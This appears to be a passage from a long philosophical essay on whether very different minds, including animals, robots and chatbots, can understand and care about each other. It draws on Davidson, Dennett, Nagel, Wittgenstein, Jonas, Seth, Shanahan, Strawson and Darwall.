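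Charity leaves room for mistakes. If the stranger says "Miru ka" of a bush at dusk, the poor light explains the error, and the interpreter can keep her translation. In Davidson's own example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. But if the friend has good eyes and a clear view, he has probably seen the boat correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently.

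To understand sentences she hasn't heard before, the interpreter needs rules for words and for combining them. Davidson borrowed the form of these rules from the logician Alfred Tarski. For German, they would yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The statement "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also correct, since snow is white and grass is green, but it doesn't tell us what the German sentence means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's answer is that the rules have to work across the whole language. A rule that made "Schnee" stand for grass would fail when German speakers pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee."

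Even then, more than one complete set of rules may fit everything the speaker does. Davidson thought this no more worrying than having two temperature scales. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 in Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 in Fahrenheit. The numbers differ, but on both scales the second rise is twice the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the overall pattern is likewise what matters in interpretation, and it stays the same across equally good sets of rules. So Davidson's account of meaning has its own invariant, the pattern that all good interpretations of a speaker share.

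### Could there be a language that nobody could translate?

Davidson argued that we can't make sense of two minds so different that nothing one thinks has a counterpart in the other. This is the extreme form of the common view that very different minds could have different conceptual schemes, meaning different systems of categories for making sense of experience.

1. Two speakers have different schemes only if neither's language translates into the other's.
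2. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate no significant part. To call it a language at all, we need a test for language that doesn't depend on translation.
3. The usual proposal is that a language either organises something or fits something, and that the something is the world or our experience.
4. Only a thing with parts can be organised. Someone can tidy the shoes and shirts in a closet, but an order to organise the closet and leave its contents alone makes no sense. If the alien language sorts things that we can also pick out, it is already a good deal like ours.
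5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. The test for an alien scheme then becomes "largely true but not translatable".
6. We have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. Tarski's own standard for a theory of truth pairs each foreign sentence with its translation into a language we know.
7. So nothing could pass as a language while wholly resisting translation.

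Davidson doubts that intermediate translators could show us that an untranslatable language exists. In his example, we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but since we couldn't make sense of Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translate".

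Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail. A language may have a word with no equivalent in another, but we can describe the gap because we understand so much of the rest of the language. He denies, however, that we have any principle for deciding whether an odd sentence expresses a strange concept or just a strange belief, so even in these cases nobody could establish that another mind had radically different concepts.

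The sixth premise looks the weakest. Goldberg (2012) explains in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* that Davidson's theory of interpretation assumes truth in order to arrive at translation, reversing Tarski, who assumed translation in order to define truth. If we understand truth well enough to build a theory of meaning on it, we may understand it well enough to suppose that an untranslatable language contains truths. Goldberg also notes that a scheme might relate to the world in ways other than organising or fitting it.

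Another objection is that the argument infers what exists from what we could recognise. A teaching outline, *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, suggests that Davidson confuses having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with its actually speaking one. Davidson would reply that meaning is public, so a well-placed interpreter could find out everything there is to it. Ellis looked for an argument supporting that reply and found that Davidson's case for it already relies on the mind being open to interpretation. Without that assumption, the argument still shows that we could never identify a wholly untranslatable language, but not that no such language could exist.

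### What an interpretable mind must share

If Davidson is right, any mind that we can interpret already shares most of our ordinary beliefs and our norms of consistency. For example, to disagree about whether a goat is sacred, two people must both believe that it is an animal that eats, moves about and was there a moment ago. In essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson extends the point to values. An interpreter must also find a speaker's desires largely intelligible, and disagreement about what is worth having presupposes a good deal of agreement about it.

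This is a different kind of invariant from the ones biologists look for. If we can only interpret minds that agree with us, then finding agreement in every mind we interpret is no evidence that minds converge. In the same way, if a fairground ride turns away anyone under 1.2 metres, the height of its riders is no evidence of how tall the other visitors are.

Davidson himself warns against announcing that all speakers share one scheme. If we can't make sense of schemes being different, he says, we can't make sense of their being the same either. Goldberg disagrees, because he sees no reason why all mutually translatable languages shouldn't make up a single scheme, just as all logically possible worlds form a set even though there could be no second such set to compare it with.

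Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reports that Davidson held that a creature has beliefs and desires if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. On this view, a flatworm that regrows its head has no beliefs or desires, and neither does a dog. The view doesn't affect steering, since the robots among the insects didn't need to interpret anyone, and it has little bearing on simple signals such as alarm calls. It matters for relations that depend on what someone has claimed, above all a mutual relationship. Even there, shared beliefs aren't enough, because someone can understand a claim and ignore it.

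### Triangulation

The interpreter in the yard assumed that "Miru ka" was about the goat. But the goat is only one cause in a chain that also includes the light it reflects, the image in the stranger's eye and the activity in his nerves. Something has to determine which of these the stranger is talking about.

Davidson compared conversation to surveying. A single sighting of a tree gives its direction but not its distance. If a surveyor sights the tree from both ends of a 100-metre line, at 45 degrees to the line, the sightings cross 50 metres from the line. The two speakers in a conversation are like the two ends of that line. The light in the stranger's eye causes only his own response, but the goat causes both his and the interpreter's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) describes the interpreter as converging on this common cause, which gives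 the speaker's words their content.

In a passage quoted in James's *Triangulating Triangulation*, Davidson says that triangulation requires two agents to respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. The stranger sees the interpreter look at the goat, and the interpreter sees him see it. If he says "Miru ka" and she looks puzzled, he can look again. Davidson thought that the idea of getting something wrong depends on this kind of exchange, and that a creature without that idea has no thoughts.

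So bodies matter because the two agents must be able to notice many of the same features of the world, and each must be able to tell what the other is responding to. What the bodies are made of doesn't matter. Davidson writes that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still think his friend was a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. The details of the sense organs don't matter much either, since blind and sighted people can perceive the same things. But Davidson expects large differences in perception, size, mobility and expressiveness to limit both communication and thought.

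Instruments can make up for some of these differences. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers, and a person with the right camera can see them too. Making the agents respond to each other is harder. A doctor can follow the chemical states of a patient's liver with blood tests, but the liver doesn't respond to the doctor as someone interpreting the results, so one side of the triangle is missing. Speed is another obstacle. If a being took a month to react to a passing goat, a human interpreter would have trouble connecting the reaction with the goat.

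### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's position is close to Davidson's but requires less. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a strategy for predicting what something will do. The observer first works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and what it can sense, and then which desires it ought to have, given its needs or purpose. She predicts that it will do whatever those beliefs and desires make sensible. A chess player can use this strategy to predict that a program will take an undefended queen, without knowing its code. Dennett contrasts this strategy with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which she assumes that a thing will work as designed.

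Dennett's assumption of rationality plays the same role as Davidson's principle of charity, but it also applies to things that don't speak. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs, and no sharp line separates people from much simpler things, even thermostats. Critics object that this makes belief a convenient fiction. Dennett replies that the patterns in behaviour are real, and that someone who predicted people purely from physics would miss them.

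The intentional stance requires less than shared beliefs and reasons, but it gives a less detailed account of what an agent believes. A dog that waits by the door at six may believe that its owner is coming home, that the door will open, or that supper is near. All three beliefs predict the waiting. Further tests could distinguish some of them, but a speaker could simply say which one it held. The intentional stance therefore works well for steering an agent, and for cooperation where each side only needs to anticipate the other. It helps less when someone needs to know what reason the other has offered.

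### Concepts we could never grasp

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks us to imagine people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They have a language and get on well enough, but they could never understand general relativity. If one of them wondered whether there were truths that his kind could never grasp, he would be right. Nagel thinks that we may be in the same position, and that this would be so even if no cleverer beings existed to notice it. (His better-known argument about bats concerns experience, not concepts.)

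The example shows that two minds can agree about goats, weather and supper while one of them has a whole range of thoughts that the other can't understand. It doesn't show a wholly untranslatable language, because nine-year-olds and adults can talk about many things. Davidson could accept this failure of understanding as long as it is partial. But the gap would be much larger than a missing word, and a person talking with a much more capable being might see no sign of it.

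Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, makes a related objection. He accepts that no interpretation can succeed without charity, but says it doesn't follow that an interpreter always has the concepts she needs to be charitable. Someone who doesn't understand cricket can't observe what a fan observes at a match, so he can't use those observations to work out what the fan means. He could learn the game from scratch, as a child learns a first language, which Baldino calls "going native". Baldino leaves open whether any real case demands this, but asks how far an Aristotelian physicist would get in a modern laboratory by matching what he heard to things he already knew how to say.

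Davidson might answer that the convert can now explain the new ideas in an enlarged version of the old language, so they were translatable after all. This reply rescues the argument but weakens its conclusion. Any language would be translatable into what ours could become, which may be very different from what it is now. The reply also assumes that the interpreter can learn, and Nagel's nine-year-olds cannot.

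### Whose mistakes?

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that the principle of charity can lead to the wrong interpretation because it favors agreement between speaker and interpreter. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight. Paul's remark would be true if he meant the man in the garden, but it is much more plausible that he means the man in front of him and has made two mistakes, at least one of which anybody would have made. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected much as her own are, so she expects him to make the errors she would make in his place.

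Davidson's later wording comes close to this. Goldberg paraphrases it as the assumption that in basic cases the speaker believes roughly what we would believe in the speaker's position. Both principles get harder to apply as the speaker's body becomes less like the interpreter's. An interpreter can easily predict that someone who can't tell red from green will pick unripe berries. But if a being has an unfamiliar sense, the interpreter has to find out what it detects before she can say which mistakes would be natural.

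Both principles also invite the charge that the interpreter finds only her own beliefs and reasoning in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that any particular attribution of belief can be overturned, even though the principle behind it can't. Suppose a dog's owner takes its lowered ears as an admission that it stole the ham. He can test this by scolding the dog on a day when it has done nothing. If it lowers its ears then too, he was projecting. Charity is therefore safe only where the interpreter can set up such tests, and typed conversation alone allows few of them.

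### Fluent talk about unseen things

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine thinks by having someone question it through a teleprinter. Davidson argued in 1990 that the test leaves out too much. From the text alone, an interrogator can learn that the machine's grammar is good and that it seems to know about the world. The answers must come from somebody's understanding, but it may be the programmer's. To find out whether the machine itself means anything by its words, the interrogator has to see how they depend on objects and events that both can observe.

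A language model trained and used only on text fails this condition. It can discuss a user's dog at length without ever having encountered a dog. Interpreting the model charitably does not expose this failure, because it learned from writers who had seen dogs and its sentences are easy to read as sensible. In Davidson's terms, the understanding behind the answers may belong to those writers.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024) that this requirement may be too strict. The text a model learns from has a history that connects its words to things, and people rely on such histories all the time. Somebody who has never seen an elm can still talk about elms, because other speakers have seen them. Davidson's side can reply that such a person first learned to talk about things they could see. The two sides disagree about whether a speaker's words can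 get all their connections to the world through other speakers, or whether the speaker must have made some of them directly.

Many current models also take in images, so a person can hold a mug up to a camera, ask about the chip in its handle, then turn the mug round and see whether the answer changes. This is much closer to what Davidson required, but he also required the right history. He imagined a computer with sensors that produces "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, only because someone programmed it to. It has no past dealings with dogs, and he denied that it means anything by the sentence. The case of a model that learned from captioned photographs is less clear. Training adjusted its responses to pictures of dogs until they matched what people had written, much as a parent corrects a child. But the people who wrote the captions were not responding to the model, so its training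 supplied at most two sides of the triangle.

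## Third view: understanding and concern depend on a living body

Davidson gave the body a small part in understanding. Two speakers have to notice the same object and see each other noticing it, but he didn't think it mattered whether they were made of flesh or silicon. Other philosophers and biologists think the body matters far more. They make two claims, which people often treat as one. The claim about understanding is that beings with very different bodies and ways of life can't make sense of each other. The claim about concern is that nothing matters to a being unless it has a living body to keep going. Either could be true without the other. A doctor who doesn't speak her patient's language can still see that he is in pain and wants it to stop. A chess player can understand exactly what a program is threatening and doubt that the program minds losing.

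### Wittgenstein's lion

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions, who may have mastered the language and still not understand the people. Likewise, we could presumably translate the lion's words and still not understand him, though his case is more extreme.

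Wittgenstein thought that words have their use within a form of life, the activities and reactions that speakers share. In one of his examples, a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. Somebody who knew nothing about building wouldn't know what the call was for. An apology depends on much more, because people learn to say sorry among others who take offence, expect amends and eventually forgive. If a lion said "I'm sorry I killed the zebra", we would recognise the English words, but as far as we know lions don't take offence, expect amends or forgive, so we wouldn't know what to expect from it next.

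So the remark would rule out understanding by translation alone, but not all understanding between lions and people, because their lives overlap. Both eat, sleep, protect their young and flinch when something hurts, and Wittgenstein suggested that talk of pain grows out of natural reactions such as crying. We would understand a lion's remarks about a thorn in its paw much more easily than its remarks about the zebra. The zoo owner John Aspinall, quoted in John Gray's *Straw Dogs*, said that Wittgenstein clearly hadn't spent much time with lions, and the overlap can grow when people do.

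A chatbot is nearly the opposite of the lion. Its words come from the human form of life, and it can apologise fluently, but it has taken very little part in the life in which people make amends. A user may not notice the difference, because a person would write the same sentences.

### The tick and the bat

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can detect and act on. His best-known example is a female tick waiting on a twig. When she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, she lets go. If she lands on hair, she crawls until she finds a bare patch, and if the patch is warm, she bores in and drinks. Uexküll reported that ticks will drink any liquid of the right temperature through a membrane, so the taste of blood plays no part. The tick responds to the acid, the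 touch of hair and the warmth, but not to the mammal as such. Biologists have since found that ticks also detect other things, including carbon dioxide, and that many species grab a passing animal instead of dropping onto it, but a tick still detects only part of the world around it.

If Uexküll is right, a signal works only if the receiver can detect it, and two animals in the same meadow may have no object in common to exchange signals about. That is a serious obstacle to triangulation. But Uexküll worked out the tick's *Umwelt* by experiment, without having a tick's senses, and anyone with a warm membrane can use his results to steer a tick, though the tick can't do the same to a person. Two creatures with mismatched senses can therefore still have a one-sided relation, in which only one knows what the other responds to.

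Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) raises a different problem. Nagel assumes that bats have experiences and asks what it is like for them to find their way by the echoes of their own shrieks. He can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down all day, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He concludes that human language can't express some facts about experience.

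This would prevent us from knowing the bat's experience from the inside, but we could still learn what the bat prefers, for example by offering it two roosts, and give it the one it chooses. Nagel says that he also can't access the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that the person presumably can't access his, yet each can believe that the other has experiences. People form friendships across such gaps, so a close relationship can't depend on knowing what it is like to be the other.

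### Concepts from the body

The body would be a greater obstacle if it also shaped abstract thought. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract ideas largely through bodily experience. People say that prices rise, that spirits sink, and that someone attacked the weak points in an argument. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), Lakoff and Johnson traced many such metaphors to childhood experiences. A child who pours water into a glass sees the level go up as the amount increases, and a child being held feels warmth and affection together. *Metaphors We Live By* asks what "up" could mean to a spherical being that lived outside any gravitational field.

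The sphere would have to learn "rising prices" as an odd idiom, but if it could count, it could still have the idea of a larger amount. Lakoff and Johnson's examples support the claim that people often use bodily concepts to think about abstract ones. To rule out shared abstract concepts between beings with unlike bodies, they would need the stronger claim that such concepts can't be formed any other way. Studies of colour knowledge in blind people and of bodily concepts in language models can help test that claim. People with the same kind of body can also use different metaphors. Speakers of Aymara, in the Andes, talk of the past as in front of them and the future as behind, unlike speakers of English.

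Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, apply the idea to robots. They think people and robots will collaborate closely only if their minds have an equivalent structure, which the robot would have to develop through first-hand experience. They propose starting with "baby" robots that have a few basic abilities and learn the rest from human companions. Part of their evidence is that people use much the same brain processes, with similar timing, when they imagine an action as when they perform it.

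That evidence is about how people think, and it doesn't show whether their partners must think the same way. A guide dog learns to steer its owner around low branches that the dog could walk under. This shows that an agent can allow for bodily needs it doesn't have, though not that partners' minds can differ in structure, since dogs are also mammals. Sandini and colleagues also estimate that both their baby robots and the main alternative, robots run by large AI models, are decades from practical use, so nobody has yet compared how well people get on with each.

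### Something to lose

The argument about concern begins with metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that a stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism stays alive only by replacing its matter. It must take in food and get rid of waste, or it dies. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but "the organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Some things in an organism's surroundings are therefore good for it and others bad, and Jonas thought that this is where concern starts.

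Jonas would reject Levin's comparison between a thermostat and a cell. The thermostat has a goal in the control sense, but a cold room doesn't threaten it. Someone can switch it off for a year without harming it, whereas a mouse can't survive ten minutes without oxygen.

Tardigrades are one exception. These tiny animals can dry out until their metabolism all but stops, then revive in water. Crushing a dried tardigrade seems to deprive it of something, which suggests that an agent can have something to lose even while it is inactive. If so, a machine's ability to stop and restart isn't enough to show that it has nothing to lose.

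Jonas influenced enactivism, a school that explains minds through the activity of living bodies. One of its founders, Francisco Varela, had earlier worked with Humberto Maturana on autopoiesis, a cell's continual production of its own parts and boundary. Enactivists say that sugar is only a molecule until a bacterium's need for it makes it food.

In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that this account doesn't explain how something can be slightly bad for a system, because a system that merely produces itself is either intact or gone. He added that the system must also register how close it is to breaking down and act before it does. This brings enactivism closer to Levin's view, since a feedback loop also registers a distance and reduces it. But the two sides still differ over where the limit comes from. A person can move a thermostat's setpoint from 20 °C to 25 °C without harming the thermostat,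 but a bacterium's need for energy comes from what it takes to stay alive, and nobody else can change it by choice.

### Where a machine's goals come from

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing makes the parts that keep it going, to argue that AI systems aren't agents. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only inside the cell, where conditions are carefully regulated. The membrane is made of those same proteins and fats, and it regulates the conditions inside by controlling what enters and leaves. A candle flame also keeps going by using up fuel, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make its own wick.

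Jaeger concludes that an organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and that nobody gave it this goal. An algorithm gets its objective, its data and its computer from people, so he says it always acts on somebody's behalf. He points out that engineers keep software separate from hardware, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production but doubts that an imitation would be alive, and he expects artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biology laboratory. Jaeger also argues that algorithms can't cope with ill-defined problems. That claim is about ability and has little bearing on concern, because a very capable machine could still have nothing at stake.

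The fact that a machine's goals came from outside it is a weak reason to deny that it has any. A sheepdog's urge to herd comes from generations of breeders, but it is still the dog's urge. Jaeger could answer that the dog also has a life of its own to maintain. But then his argument would depend on self-maintenance, and who supplied the goal would not matter.

He also says that agency requires no thought or intention, so even bacteria count as agents. A bacterium may have something at stake, but nobody can reason with it or hurt its feelings, so a further argument is needed to show that a being with something at stake also has feelings.

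### Feeling and staying alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes such an argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

Seth thinks perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. The brain uses guesses about the outside world mostly to find out what is there, and guesses about the inside of the body mostly to control it. For example, it raises blood pressure when a person stands up, which prevents a faint. He suggests that emotions and moods depend on these guesses about the body, which would explain why they feel good or bad and would make feeling part of how an animal keeps itself alive.

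He adds that even single cells work to stay alive. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes may protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same spike may both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. A computer that copied only the signals would leave out the maintenance. It might still behave intelligently, because Seth thinks intelligence depends on what a system does. But he doubts it would feel anything, just as nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm.

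If he is right, people can still steer today's AI systems, exchange messages with them and get work done with them. But only the person would be able to care about the other. A chatbot that says it is sorry to hear about a bereavement would feel no sorrow, and a user who insults it would not hurt it.

Seth doesn't claim to have proved this. He distinguishes the view that we can understand consciousness only in the light of our living nature from the stronger view that consciousness depends on a living substrate, and he says the weaker view is easier to defend. The weaker view could be true even if a machine had feelings of some other kind. Only the stronger view would exclude machines, and Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. A machine that had the properties that matter without being alive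 could have the feelings too. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a generally friendly review, adds that readers often can't tell how much weight Seth gives each consideration.

### How much living tissue?

Levin asks how many living cells a robot needs before it has real goals, and the same question applies to feelings. His reply to Seth, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of living and manufactured parts, bodies that act in unfamiliar spaces, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of.

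As with the evolution of goals, a gradual series doesn't show that its two ends are alike. The proportion of living tissue may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a typical hybrot, neurons in a dish steer a robot away from walls, while an incubator keeps them warm and a technician changes their nutrient fluid. The neurons are alive, but they are no worse off if the robot hits a wall, so their survival doesn't depend on how well they steer. An electronic pacemaker is the opposite case, because it isn't alive but a person's life may depend on it.

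A follower of Jonas can therefore ask whether a system's actions help to keep it in existence, regardless of how many of its parts are living cells. Someone who takes this approach answers Levin's question about proportions but also concedes much of his position, because a machine might pass the test.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Seth accepts that life need not be carbon-based, and he cites Levin's xenobots as evidence of how much living matter can do. They differ more over which mistake to fear. Seth worries that people will be too quick to credit machines with minds. Levin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligences*, expects people to create and become many new kinds of being, and worries about how they will recognise "their sentient allies in unfamiliar guises".

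### Other ways to have something at stake

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 building robots with needs of their own. Such a robot would have a soft body full of sensors, so it could be damaged and detect the damage, and it would have to keep its own condition within safe limits. Man and Damasio suggested that a machine of this kind might develop an equivalent of feeling. They did not report on a working robot, so their proposal doesn't show that feeling would follow.

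A robot with a flat battery can usually carry on as before once somebody recharges it. But suppose engineers stored everything it had learned in a memory that a power failure erases. The robot would then have something to lose that recharging could not restore, even though it has no metabolism. Someone who sides with Jonas and still says that nothing is at stake for this robot has to explain why replacing one's own matter is so important, when the danger of permanent loss can exist without it.

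Many human concerns also have little to do with survival. A hunger striker may accept death for a political cause. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception that biologists can mostly explain by its benefits to relatives, and suicide as a peculiarity of the human condition. An enactivist can add that the hunger striker's cause matters to her only because she is a living being who grew up among others. Even if that is how people come to care, it doesn't show that caring couldn't arise in another way.

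Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, argue that a goal can give a program concerns of its own, as the need to survive does for living things in Jonas's account. They answer the claim that only living things have motives of their own by pointing out that a bacterium, like a program, just follows rules, in its case those of physics and chemistry. Their program starts with no information about its own goals. It observes itself acting, then works out which state its actions seem to aim at, what each action requires and which steps must come first. An event is important to the program if it helps or hinders that goal.

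They call this a "cold" concern, meaning that the program has the information that something matters to its goal but no feeling about it. Even this kind of concern is weaker than it sounds, because the program can interpret its behaviour as aiming at a goal that plays no part in producing that behaviour.

A cold concern that guides behaviour would be enough for much cooperation. A colleague who tracks the deadline and warns the team about delays is useful whether or not she feels anxious about it. Whether a concern is felt matters more when somebody asks to be spared. If the request comes from a being that can suffer, that is a reason to stop. Ignoring the same request from a system with only cold concerns would block one of its goals, but it is much less clear that this would wrong the system.

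### Meeting a strange mind

Seth thinks there is a fact about whether a machine is conscious, whatever people agree to say. Murray Shanahan disagrees. His *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) follows Wittgenstein and examines how people use words such as "pain" and "aware". They use these words primarily among people who live together, look at the same things, hand each other objects and wince at each other's burns. With animals and infants, who can't talk, they rely on purposeful movement, such as what a creature approaches, avoids or picks up. So to treat a strange being as a fellow mind, people would have to be able to meet it in a shared world and discern some purpose in what it does there.

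The octopus is an easy case. A diver can follow one, touch it and put new objects within its reach. These encounters and research on octopus behaviour and nervous systems have changed how people treat octopuses, without anyone having to know what it is like to be one. An expert review found with high confidence that they meet seven of eight criteria for sentience, and in 2022 the UK Parliament passed a law recognising them as sentient.

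Shanahan also imagines a featureless white cube found on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it amount to a computation, and then that the computation simulates a world of objects, including an agent's body. Engineers find a way to insert another object into that world and control it from outside. People could then approach the agent, put things in its way and see what it does. They still wouldn't know whether to call it conscious, but they would be in much the same position as the diver with the octopus. The story assumes that the agent acts at roughly human speed, though Shanahan points out that even plants act more slowly than that.

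This middle position requires a body but not a living one. A robot could qualify, and so could a character in a virtual world if it handled unfamiliar objects sensibly and kept pursuing its goals when a visitor interfered. Shanahan excluded the chatbots of 2024 because he thought no one could be with them in a shared world, even though they could search the web and interpret photographs. He left open whether an AI system in a phone could qualify if it sees and hears the same things as its owner, since the two can talk about the same objects but the system can't move or touch anything.

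Shanahan thinks meeting the being would only raise the question of whether it is conscious. He expects people to spend time with it, compare notes and argue, perhaps without ever agreeing. If nobody could make any sense of its behaviour, he thinks the language of consciousness would be of no use in describing it, and there would be no hidden fact about its experience for us to miss. Nagel and Seth would say there might be such a fact.

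One difficulty for Shanahan is that agreement can be mistaken. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns didn't feel pain. Doctors later concluded that the babies had been suffering all along. Shanahan can reply that the evidence that changed their minds, such as stress hormones and recovery after surgery, was public. He also allows that people who talk about truth always take it to be more than agreement. But this reply works because newborns are so like us, and with a very strange being we might never find the evidence that would correct us.

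### Beings without bodies

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, returns to chatbots and asks whether we could extend the language of consciousness to them. He calls them "disembodied" because they have no body in one place through which they continuously perceive and act in a lasting world shared with others, although they do run on physical computers in data centres. He discusses only text-only systems like those of early 2024, without tools or memory between conversations, so his conclusions apply less directly to the many current systems that have them.

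He sees a reason not to extend words like "conscious" to chatbots, since those words belong to life among embodied people. But people in every culture have also talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so the idea of a mind without a body isn't new. He places chatbots at the very edge of what we can make sense of, because they are close to us in language but otherwise stranger than a bee or an octopus.

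Chatbots are strange partly because of their relation to time. A computer can pause for a second or a year between any two words of an answer without changing the answer, but a cook can't pause while a pan is boiling over. It is also unclear who the other party in a relationship with a chatbot would be. When a chatbot says "I", the word might refer to the trained model, to the process running on the company's machines, or to a single conversation. Shanahan thinks that no hidden fact determines which of these is meant, and that users and chatbots can switch between them as the context requires.

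That does no harm when somebody wants help with a letter, but it matters more if they want a companion. The model carries on conversations with many people at once, and in the systems Shanahan describes, none has access to the others. A conversation is also a piece of text, which a user can copy, edit or rewind. After a quarrel, the user can go back to the message that started it, write something kinder, and continue with a partner that has no record of the quarrel.

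## Fourth view: relationship requires that each side can answer to the other

On the fourth view, a mutual relationship requires each side to count the other's claims as reasons and to be able to answer for ignoring them. Someone can predict another agent perfectly, or trade with it every day, without either. A customer who loses a coin in a vending machine complains to its owner, because the machine can't answer for keeping the money. An exchange also falls short of a mutual relationship when a user removes a quarrel with a chatbot by rewriting the message that started it, because nobody has apologised or forgiven anyone.

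### Resenting people and managing them

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson describes how much people care about the attitudes behind others' actions. Having a hand trodden on by accident may hurt as much as having it trodden on out of contempt, but the contempt causes a resentment that the accident doesn't. People also feel grateful for help that someone intended, but not for a lucky side effect of that person's plans. He calls these responses reactive attitudes and contrasts them with the objective attitude, in which someone sees another person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

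If someone steps on your hand, learning that he didn't see it cancels your resentment, but you would still resent him if he did it on purpose tomorrow. Learning that he's only a child changes what you expect of him altogether, and you start thinking about how to teach him to look where he's going.

Strawson says the objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not gratitude, forgiveness or the love that two adults feel for each other. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to another person can fight, talk to and even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them. A police negotiator, for example, may trade food for hostages while thinking only about which offers will work. Two agents can therefore cooperate, at least for the length of a deal, without the kind of relationship this view is about.

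These attitudes are a poor guide to what the other agent is like. People swear at printers, and Strawson points out that they can also take an objective view of ordinary adults for a while, as a tired shop assistant might with a rude customer. To find out when resentment makes sense, we need to know what its target must be able to do.

### A foot on someone else's foot

Stephen Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) starts from an example in which a man is standing on a woman's foot. She could get him to see that she is in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. This gives him a reason to move, but a bystander who could pull him off would have the same reason. She needn't speak to him, since a whimper might be enough.

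She could also tell him to get off. He can accept this as a reason only if he accepts that she has the authority to demand it, and therefore that she may complain if he doesn't move. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason because it depends on one person's standing to address a claim to another.

He also imagines a man who takes great care never to step on anyone's foot but thinks nobody has any business demanding this of him. Both this man and a robot with a strict rule about feet would be safe to stand next to. But if either of them stepped on someone's foot by accident, they would treat it as a breach of their own rule, not as something to answer to that person for.

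One way to tell the two apart is to withdraw the claim. If the woman says, "Never mind, stay there," a man who was responding to her claim no longer has that reason to move, but the robot's rule about feet still applies. The test isn't conclusive, because an engineer could add an exception for people who say they don't mind.

Darwall defines authority, valid claims, accountability and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. For example, a woman has authority over a man in some matter if and only if he has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid claims and is responsible to her for doing so. Darwall denies that premises involving none of these four concepts can establish a conclusion about any of them. The world may well be better if the man does something, but it doesn't follow that anybody may demand that he do it.

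The circle also includes unequal relations. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups may warn him that she will put him in detention if he doesn't. The warning would be a mere threat if she had no authority over him, but because she does, she is treating him as someone who can see for himself that he ought to obey and would be to blame if he didn't. Darwall concludes that any demand, even in an unequal relation, presupposes that both sides have an equal basic authority as beings who can hold themselves responsible. By contrast, a doctor can advise a confused patient to take a pill without assuming that the patient could ever see why.

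In an interview, Darwall (2006), in *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, includes requests and reproaches along with demands. To take part in any of these exchanges, an agent needs to be able to:

- recognise that someone is making a claim on it, and make claims of its own
- tell a claim that someone has the standing to make from a threat or a wish
- act because of the claim, and not only to get a reward or avoid a penalty
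- hold itself responsible, which includes judging its own conduct from a point of view it shares with the other side.

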